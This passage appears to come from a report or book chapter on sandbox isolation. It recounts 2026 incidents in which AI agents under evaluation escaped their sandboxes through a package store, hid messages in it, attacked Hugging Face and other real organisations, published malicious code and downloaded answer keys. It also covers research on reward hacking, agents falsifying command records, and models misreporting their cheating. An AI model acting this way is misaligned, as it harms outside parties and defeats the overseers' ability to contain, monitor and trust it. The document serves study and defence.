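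A channel of about 0.05 bits per use remained on the Intel processor. Ge and colleagues attribute it to the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before a program requests it, because switching the prefetcher off removed most of the channel. The processor had no instruction to reset this circuit fully, so the kernel could not close the channel by itself. Other researchers later added such an instruction to a simple open-source processor. *fence.t.s* (2024) extends the idea to a faster commercial design, where it closed every timing channel within the core and reduced performance by 1.0 percent.

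Time protection doesn't cover the connections that carry data between cores and memory. A program can signal to another on a different core by varying how heavily it uses these connections, since the other can detect how much capacity is left. Ge and colleagues avoid this covert channel by running only one group of mutually trusting programs at a time across all cores. Cloud companies would find that too expensive, though Ge and colleagues think these connections probably can't serve as side channels.

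### Why a correct program can have a timing channel

The seL4 Foundation has announced a complete proof that, under a list of assumptions, seL4 keeps applications isolated on a common family of Arm processors. Such a proof can be correct and still leave timing channels open. A proof of functional correctness shows that a program does only what its specification allows. seL4's specification describes which data each operation may read and change, and the proofs rule out storage channels, but Heiser and colleagues explain that the approach "has no concept of time". GnuPG's decryption would have passed a proof that it always returns the right answer, even though the time between its steps revealed the key.

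Correctness does not guarantee secrecy either, even when programs can't measure time. Buckley and colleagues describe a function that is supposed to return a random number but whose specification requires only a whole number. A version that returns another user's secret number meets this specification. The original seL4 proofs avoid the problem by specifying exactly what each program can observe. Timing can't be specified this way because processor makers deliberately leave the workings of caches and prediction circuits out of the instruction set so that they can change them.

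Heiser and colleagues propose proving only that an instruction's running time depends on parts of the hardware that other programs can't influence, without calculating how long the instruction takes. This turns a question about time into one about which programs can use which hardware. Checking the kernel's fixed waiting time then requires only a simple comparison of clock readings.

Buckley and colleagues formalized the proposal mathematically. They required every address that a program might use to stay within that program's own part of the cache. They considered all possible addresses because processors reorder their work, which made it impossible to list the exact sequence in which a program uses memory. They proved that time protection follows if the kernel meets this condition and the hardware resets as specified.

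Their proof covers a single core without hyperthreading, running programs that never communicate with each other. They had also not finished connecting it to the existing seL4 proofs, which run to well over a million lines. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) described new ways for protected programs to send messages in one direction without opening a timing channel in the other, but these had not yet been proved to work as intended.

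## Sandboxes that were not closed: the incidents of 2026

Disclosures in July and August 2026 showed that evaluators had often left ways out of their sandboxes that were far easier to use than timing channels. AI agents taking cybersecurity tests had reached the public internet, and in most cases they then acted against real companies or people. In the largest and best-documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

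### What "isolated" meant

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the test environment as isolated, but the environment still had some connections. Each agent worked in a container with a command line, Python and sometimes a browser. OpenAI controlled each container's network access separately, with rules that varied by task.

Programmers routinely install software packages, and an agent that can't do this will fail many tasks for uninteresting reasons. OpenAI therefore ran its own package store using JFrog's Artifactory software. The containers got packages from this store, so they didn't have to contact public sites for them. For some tasks, agents could also view web pages through a second service that applied central rules.

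"No internet access" was therefore an abstraction. An agent had no direct connection, but it could send requests to a machine that had one. The isolation held only as long as that machine did nothing for agents except supply packages. Many containers also used the same store with the same credentials (keys that grant access), so agents that were supposed to work separately shared access to it.

### From blocked tasks to Hugging Face

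On May 8, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the package store fetch the documents and failed, but the attempt left a file in the store. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it could not reach. It reasoned that some other agent might have the database, and left a note in the store asking for it. By May 13, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. Leaving notes did not require a security flaw, because the agents' shared credentials allowed them to write files.

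By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the store, partly with information from the notes. They exploited a request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send network requests on their behalf. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.

In June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym began to use the store in the same way. ExploitGym measures whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack, and OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that block such work in its released products. On June 26, agents exploited a flaw in how the store issued credentials and made themselves administrators. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to get into the network.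 The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents' traffic made the store unavailable late on July 4. Staff then found the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the store, removed the shared credentials from new tasks and blocked the weak points they knew about. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board.

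Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, might hold material about their tasks. On July 10, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. Between July 11 and July 13, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run programs on 41 of its production servers. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories.

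Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led staff to stop the ExploitGym runs. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21.

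By July 19, agents had also got deep into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Along the way, they escaped a container and took control of its host machine through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel that the container and host shared. This break-in played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Notes in a store for software

The message board was a covert channel because OpenAI had provided the store to supply software, not to carry messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how it worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Both are AI safety organisations.

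The store kept a record of what its users had fetched, which every user could see. Agents looking for a way to cheat noticed requests that they had not made, and concluded that other agents were running in parallel. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, JFrog did not specifically design Artifactory to stop its users from communicating. The channel did not require a malfunction. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that a shared package store would carry only packages.

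This also explains why the July repairs did not stop the agents from leaving messages. OpenAI had removed the shared credentials, so the agents switched from writing notes in files to putting messages in folder names. Creating a folder required only the minimal permissions an agent needed to install packages. To close the channel, OpenAI would have had to give each agent a separate store or no store at all.

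The channel also had far more capacity than the timing channels that researchers have measured. Wijk and colleagues examined a copy of the main board that held about 1.2 million entries. These made up roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The same part of the store held almost 19 million other entries, and the investigators had the impression from a sample that fewer than 5 percent of those came from ordinary use.

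Notes also outlasted the agents that wrote them. On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues had warned about this kind of contact between tests.

### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits OpenAI's statement that the research model was mainly responsible. Both reports connect the behaviour to tasks the agents could not solve as intended.

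OpenAI says the agents wanted solutions from Hugging Face so they could cheat, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In each ExploitGym task, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves it broke into the target. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained in the intended way. Much of their joint effort, including the attack, went into getting around this check.

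OpenAI had never turned on such a check. As Wijk and colleagues understand the setup, an agent could have submitted the flag it had worked out and passed.

The disagreement is partly about emphasis, because OpenAI also describes agents trying to hide how they had obtained a flag, but it still matters for prevention. Keeping the solutions off the internet would have removed the agents' motive if they were after solutions, but not if they were after the scorer, since they already had the answers.

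The reports are harder to reconcile on whether agents altered the records of their own actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of their collection, in which an agent had made the record show one command while the computer ran another. All of these were small and obvious tests, and the investigators found no case of an agent using the trick to hide anything important. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors see a different record from the one the investigators received. In either case, part of the transcript came from a machine that the agent had partly taken over, so an evaluator could not trust it without checking it. Coding benchmarks have the same problem when the program under test writes its own results.

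OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the first notes in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, although the investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that the model made errors and may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

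### Doors left open

In the disclosures that followed, the agents mostly did not have to break out of anything.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Who ran the test | Models | How agents reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | Unreleased research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | By exploiting flaws in the package store |
| July 30 | Irregular, for Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, unreleased research model | Connection left open by mistake |
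| August 4 | UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Connection open on purpose |
| August 5 | Irregular, for Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Connection left open by mistake |
| August | Irregular, for OpenAI | OpenAI models | Connection left open by mistake |
| Early August | Frontier Security | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | Connection left open by mistake |

Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models had gained access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. The tests took place in environments run by Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding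 between the two companies.

The models got into the real systems with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. In one test, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website, so Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. The model had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

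The false description had therefore misled the models as well as the people running the test, but it doesn't excuse everything the models did next. Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after recognising that the company was real, while the research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic later added a fourth incident, from January 2026. Its first search had missed this incident because the search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

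In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said that the model exploited a vulnerability "in a third-party service". Irregular replied that this was the issue Anthropic had already disclosed and was not a "sandbox escape". The two statements are compatible because the model exploited a flaw in the victim's service, not in the sandbox. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to question Meta's own containment and monitoring.

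OpenAI reported that its models had also reached the internet in one of Irregular's tests, and that a fictional target had again shared its name with a real domain. CyberScoop quotes Irregular as saying that internet access was "unintentionally made available". Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) points out that one small company was behind incidents at three large ones. The three disclosures are therefore more like three reports of one mistake than three independent failures.

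The account of Kimi K3 comes from its tester, Frontier Security, not its developer, Moonshot AI. According to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the model found that it could reach the code-hosting site GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's answer key and read the solution. It attacked nobody and, like the coding agents that copied published bug fixes, got a false score without doing harm outside the test.

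Frontier Security had built its sandbox with Inspect, free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Neither organization disputes that the connection was open. Frontier described it as a leak in the sandbox, but eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that AISI called this inaccurate and said users are responsible for configuring the software. Frontier says it never intended to allow internet access.

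In AISI's own incident, agents had internet access because AISI had given it to them for downloading tools, not because of a flaw or a mistake in the network settings. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Another finding was that one agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, which shows that leaving notes did not depend on OpenAI's package store or models. Later agents found and reused accounts that this agent had left behind.

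OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that agents had in rare cases learned to communicate through improvised channels, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. It believes the behaviour arose from training with an official collaboration tool, where sharing information with other agents helped.

### Configuration failure or new capability

These events can be read as ordinary configuration failures. Anthropic describes its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and Irregular stresses that nothing sophisticated took place. The events can also be read as a sign that AI agents can now do things that earlier security measures were not designed to handle. OpenAI calls the attack on Hugging Face the first known case of an automated group of agents acting offensively without authorisation.

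Correct settings would have prevented the incidents in Irregular's tests and the Kimi K3 test, because a closed connection would have kept the models away from real systems and published answers. What the models did after getting through the open connection is some evidence of their abilities and judgement, but getting through it required very little skill.

OpenAI's case, by contrast, is hard to call a configuration failure without stretching the term to cover every undiscovered flaw in every service that an agent can reach. On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its container tried to reach the internet, and the network controls, which were set correctly, blocked it. It then got out through the package store by exploiting a flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. Agents had also regained internet access within two days of a repair that closed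 the holes OpenAI knew of.

The number of agents also mattered. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, for example by trying to crash their own target program to see what the store would do next. A single agent could not risk such experiments. The investigators say they can't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much only distracted them.

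But the attack depended heavily on ordinary mistakes. OpenAI gave untrusted agents shared credentials to a service that could reach the internet. Its staff let the run continue after the June alert and restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the store. Hugging Face users had left working credentials in public. OpenAI itself writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

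So most of the agents got out because of how their sandboxes were configured, but closing the known routes was not enough at OpenAI because of the agents' capabilities. AISI's case involved both configuration and capability. Its staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. The setting stayed the same as models improved, and AISI says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

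Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The incidents of 2026 can't show whether they are right, because all of these agents were in environments with the basic mistakes.

The agents in these disclosures used open connections, exposed credentials, and flaws in software such as the package store and the Linux kernel. None of the disclosures describes an agent using a hardware leak, and no agent is known to have flipped bits with Rowhammer or read a secret from a shared cache. An agent would have had little reason to try while these other routes were available. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) tests models on container escapes that also rely on misconfigurations and software flaws.

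### Repairs

OpenAI first removed the services that had undermined the isolation. On July 20, it blocked ExploitGym from running, denied all outbound network access from the affected research environment and cut the environment off from the package store, which it later removed. It also reported the store's flaws to JFrog and worked with the company to test the patches. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model.

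Under its longer-term plan, OpenAI no longer relies on any single barrier. High-risk code must run in virtual machines. Each has its own operating system kernel, so a kernel flaw inside one does not by itself expose the host, whereas a kernel flaw in an ordinary container would. Because agents took over a virtual machine on July 9, OpenAI is also adding two separate layers of network control, one around each sandbox and one around the wider cluster of machines. The old rules did not cover indirect access to the internet through another service. The new rules forbid high-risk tasks both direct and indirect access, although some may use a service that holds stored copies of web pages.

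These measures make the environment less useful, because agents that can't install software or look anything up will fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to their ability. AISI hopes to limit this problem with finer network controls that require staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. The Next Web reports similar advice from Frontier Security, which recommends blocking the network by default, allowing as few connections as possible, and auditing what the model did as well as its final answer.

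Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. It plans to monitor transcripts continuously and check its contractors' environments more rigorously. It also thinks a prompt stating clearly which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes changes made since the incidents.

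Instructions can greatly change how agents behave. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software from its coding product, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. This precaution takes little effort, but it does not rule out attacks. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, even a rare attack could give other agents something to build on.

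OpenAI is also extending the automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning to training and testing. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. An alert alone would not have been enough, since the one on June 27 had already led staff to the message board. Under the new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

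## How AI systems come to find leaks

The OpenAI agents that took over the package store in 2026 were looking for a way past their restrictions, whereas Karl Sims's simulated swimmers exploited their simulator thoroughly without looking for anything. The difference matters to an evaluator because a system that can read documentation may easily find a flaw that would almost never turn up by chance.

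AI systems find leaks in three main ways. Blind search, such as simulated evolution, tries random changes and keeps those that score well. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely after it has earned reward, so a system that exploits a leak by accident can learn to do so regularly. A language model can also use what it learned about computers in training to search for flaws deliberately.

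### Accidents that pay

Blind search needs no concept of a bug because the score is the only information it uses. The evolved circuits that turned into radios came about this way. Whether such a search finds a particular flaw depends mainly on how often a random change triggers it and how many candidates the search tries. If each candidate has an independent chance *p* of triggering the flaw, the chance that at least one of *N* candidates does so is

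1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each candidate independently has a one-in-a-million chance *p* of finding the flaw, 10,000 candidates have about a 1 percent chance of finding it, and three million have about a 95 percent chance. Real candidates are not independent, because each generation descends from the highest-scoring candidates in the previous one. This helps the search when a partial exploit scores slightly better than none.

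Reinforcement learning also depends on luck at first, since an agent can't learn from an exploit it has never tried. In a simple version, the agent keeps a preference *h* for each action and chooses action *a* with probability

π(*a*) = exp(*h*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*h*(*b*))

where the sum covers all the actions. When action *a* earns a reward *r*, the agent raises its preference by α*r*(1 − π(*a*)) and lowers the preference for every other action *b* by α*r*π(*b*), where α sets the speed of learning. Suppose there are 100 equally likely actions, α is 0.1, and the only action that pays is one that triggers a bug and earns a reward of 10. A single lucky success raises that action's probability from 1 percent to 2.7 percent, and five successes raise it to about 47 percent. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the designers meant to pay for that action.

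The agent's early behavior therefore matters a great deal. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft, first by imitating videos of human players and then by reinforcement learning. A glitch in the game could make an item appear in a player's inventory that the player had not made. The item was useless, but the reward software counted anything in the inventory as real and gave a reward for it. Agents that started from imitation of all kinds of play learned to trigger the glitch, never built a real crafting table, and so never made a pickaxe.

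Agents that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games faced the same glitch but did not get stuck exploiting it. The two groups differed only in their starting habits. The researchers think these agents were already good at making basic tools. An agent that regularly uses its tools loses later rewards whenever it makes a fake one, so the trick is no longer worthwhile.

### A hallucinated goal in NetHack

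A skilled agent can also find a flaw that less skilled agents never reach. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play the dungeon game NetHack. Their hardest task rewarded the agent for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

Their method added a second reward to the one for finding the Oracle. Llama 2, a language model, read pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and chose the more promising one in each pair. The researchers trained a smaller network to turn these choices into a numerical reward for the agent. The agent then succeeded in about 30 percent of games according to the paper, or 40 percent according to Dharna and colleagues.

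Researchers who watched the agent play found that it almost never left the first level. It waited, often for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating the mold made it hallucinate, so other monsters took on random appearances. It then stood beside a monster without attacking until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The task software declared success because it checked only the neighbouring character's appearance, on the assumption that anything that looked like the Oracle was the Oracle.

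The agent trained on the task reward alone did not find this exploit. The language model's reward had taught the other agent to survive and fight, which it needed for the exploit as much as for the intended task. Being better at each step makes an agent far more likely to complete the whole sequence. If an exploit takes five steps, for example, an agent that gets each one right a tenth of the time completes it once in 100,000 attempts, compared with once in 32 for an agent that gets each one right half the time. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because neither reward produced the exploit by itself. The language model did not choose the moves, so the agent still found the exploit by accident, and reinforcement learning then made the behavior permanent.

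Dharna and colleagues take the case as a warning that an environment may contain exploits that earlier methods were too weak to reach. This single case supports that warning well, but it doesn't show that a stronger agent will always prefer the exploit. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much, the resulting agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. They also tried the method on a repaired task that counted success only when the agent was not hallucinating, and it still worked, but less often.

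### Learning systems aimed at processors

Researchers have also deliberately used reinforcement learning to look for hardware leaks. *AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for cache timing attacks into a guessing game. One program held a secret that affected which memory it used. The agent could access its own memory and time the access, let the other program run, and guess the secret. It received a reward for a correct guess, a penalty for a wrong one, and a small penalty for every step, which favoured short attacks.

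On simulated caches and on real processors, the agent rediscovered known kinds of attack without a description of how the cache worked. It also found a new attack that leaked data up to 71 percent faster than existing attacks of a similar type. The new attack evaded detectors that count how often data is missing from the cache, because the detectors' designers had assumed that an attack would raise that count. AutoCAT also got past a cache design that locks protected data in place. Luo and colleagues intend AutoCAT for testing such defences before anyone relies on them. The broader remedy is to separate programs more completely, as Ge and colleagues aimed to do with time protection.

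The second system searched for flaws like Spectre and Meltdown. In *µRL* (Tol, Derya and Sunar, 2025), an agent assembled short sequences of processor instructions and ran them on two Intel chips, choosing from 12,598 instructions on one and 3,996 on the other. The researchers collected 47 days' worth of data across the two chips, and the longest training run took ten and a half days. After analysing the results by hand, they identified eight classes of behaviour that they believe nobody had documented, only two of which appeared on both chips.

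Each class is a way to make a processor start work that it later discards, which is only one part of an attack. To show that the discovery mattered, Tol and colleagues used one class to read a secret they had placed in the operating system's memory, but they first had to switch off the protection that Linux gained after Meltdown, which would have blocked the attack. They argue that the underlying hardware behaviour remains and could matter to other software.

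Both systems found things that specialists had missed, but the researchers had already chosen the target and built the software that recognised a leak. Tol and colleagues also gave some reward to sequences that made the processor discard work, even if no data leaked. An ordinary benchmark task would not reward partial progress towards a hardware exploit. These experiments are therefore good evidence that learning systems can find such leaks when someone sets up the search, but weak evidence that an agent would come across one while doing something else.

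### Looking for a flaw on purpose

A language model can use documents to work out where a flaw is likely to be. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Apple's iOS. A language model read the system's documentation and suggested measurements that might reveal what a user was doing. A separate checker rejected suggestions that contradicted the documentation, that an ordinary app could not carry out, or that revealed nothing in a quick trial. The checker was necessary because language models also propose measurements that don't exist.

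People had again chosen the goal, and the process produced 39 measurements that nobody had previously reported. Combined with known ones, they could be used to identify, with 98.1 percent accuracy, which of 100 apps was open. Apple lets ordinary apps read some statistics about the whole device, assuming that these reveal little about any one app. It had already made some of the known statistics coarser and less frequent. Xu and colleagues reported the new ones in January 2026, and Apple was still examining them when the paper was written.

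Models can also look for leaks while working on an unrelated task. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models ordinary jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each job had an honest solution and some shortcuts. In one, the model had to pick out certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its workspace, noticed a folder of the grader's data that the instructions had not mentioned, and copied the answers in two steps. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model. It read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never opened the model file, and handed in an empty model file along with invented results.

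These cases are hard to explain as accidents that had earned reward. The final grader ran outside the sandbox and there were no retries, so the model could not have learned the shortcut from earlier scores on the task. The reasoning also came before the exploit. Among models that showed their reasoning, 72 percent of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually about saving time. One model wrote that checking the extra folder first "would be much more efficient" than reading the logs. Evolution produces no comparable record of reasoning, and in reinforcement learning the evidence is a behaviour that becomes more common after it first earns reward.

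This evidence is limited because the other 28 percent of exploits had no stated reason, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. Not every exploit by a language model involves a search. In Wafer's account, the agent whose GPU kernel requested too much memory appears to have made a mistake that happened to pass.

Asking a model afterwards doesn't reliably show whether it knew it was cheating. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating in its cybersecurity tests and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described the forbidden action as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. A model can therefore deliberately search for a shortcut without regarding it as cheating.

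### How much depends on training

Models differed widely in how often they took the shortcuts in Thaman's benchmark. The table shows eight of the 13 models. The harder versions of the tasks had the same shortcuts, but an honest solution took a median of 23 steps instead of 12.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
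| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Ability alone doesn't explain these differences, since Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks. The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same design and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero exploited the tasks about 23 times as often, and the gap appeared in all four task families. But all of the training after the initial stage differed, so Thaman doesn't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning. The Claude models are another reason not to, because their training also included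 reinforcement learning.

The exploit rate rose on the harder versions for all 13 models. It also jumped when Thaman linked tasks into chains of five, the shortest chains that included a step the model could not check. Both results suggest that models take shortcuts more readily when honest work is long or its success is uncertain. Blocking access to the grader's files and adding stricter checks cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed.

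Most of those models are now old. The security company Gray Swan began publishing results for current ones in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

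These figures can't be compared with Thaman's because Gray Swan counts more kinds of behaviour as cheating. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. That is a bad way to reach a goal, but it doesn't exploit a leak. The differences within Gray Swan's list are still striking, especially between two Google models.

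AISI's tests support the same conclusion. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 percent of 475 runs each, with no clear trend as the models improved. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's view that training methods substantially affect cheating, "and not just raw capability".

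Training can also combine two of the routes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model mainly responsible. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) reports that the model's attempts to probe its surroundings outside the task became more common during the run, and that training rewarded them. Reinforcement learning strengthened one particular trick in the NetHack case, but here it seems to have strengthened the habit of looking for tricks, which a model can apply in environments it has never seen.

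### Tasks with no honest solution

Gomez mainly studies what an agent does when a task is broken. If a test rejects correct answers, an honest agent can't pass it, however capable it is. Gomez cites an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, in which leading models exploited deliberately impossible tasks up to 76 percent of the time.

OpenAI's ExploitGym run, which led to the attack on Hugging Face, included 198 tasks that no model had solved. According to Gomez, citing OpenAI's report, these were 22 percent of the tasks but accounted for 93 percent of what the agents discussed on their message board. This fits the idea that blocked tasks drive agents to look for other ways through. But agents would have had little reason to discuss tasks they could already solve, and a task that no model has solved may be difficult rather than blocked. The 93 percent figure reflects where the agents directed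 their effort and can't establish what would have happened without those tasks. OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four patterns that contributed to the incident.

Gomez tested whether models would reward hack less if they could report a faulty checker. Eight models tried nine programming problems whose checkers were faulty, for example because they rejected some valid solutions. Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if the model changed the test files or wrote expected answers directly into the code. Each model tried each problem five times under each of four conditions. Some conditions gave the models a tool for reporting a defect to an independent authority, and some gave them a written policy that prohibited both kinds of reward hacking. Models hardly ever reward hacked on nine comparable problems with correct checkers.

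| | No reporting tool | Reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| No written policy | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 5.3% |

The reporting tool reduced hacking both with and without the policy, but the policy alone reduced it more than the tool alone. With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely, and the two Gemini models did all the remaining hacking. The share of problems the models solved stayed at about half, so they were not giving up and filing reports instead of working.

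The models had often noticed the faults without mentioning them in their answers. They raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44 percent of all runs, but in their submitted answers in only 12 percent. Of the 154 reports they made with the reporting tool, 153 named the real defect. Such reports would be useful to an evaluator even if hacking did not fall.

All nine problems came from one benchmark, and Gomez included only models that had hacked in at least 8 percent of runs in a first screening, so 23.6 percent is not a typical rate. The tool also came with instructions that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so part of its effect may come from that advice and not from having somewhere to report. A single sentence against reward hacking, without the tool or the policy, lowered the rate to 16.9 percent.

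Instructions not to cheat can also have side effects. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks with increasingly strict warnings against cheating. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more after a warning. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure. This shift is worse for containment, because a hole in the infrastructure may let a model out of the sandbox, whereas a published solution spoils only one score.

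Gomez also argues that a report read by a person could have corrected the OpenAI agents' false belief about their scorer. That is plausible, but Gomez's agents worked alone, while the OpenAI agents talked to one another. Other researchers have found that badly behaved agents in groups may file false reports to get rid of competitors.

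## Testing an environment for leaks

Gomez's reporting tool helps only after an agent has run into a fault. Evaluators can also search for faults before an agent starts work, or plant one and see what the agent does with it. In 2026, researchers published separate tests for whether a benchmark has flaws, whether an agent will use a flaw, and whether an agent can escape a container. The results can differ, because an agent may never use the flaws in a benchmark or try to escape even if it could.

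### Does the benchmark have flaws?

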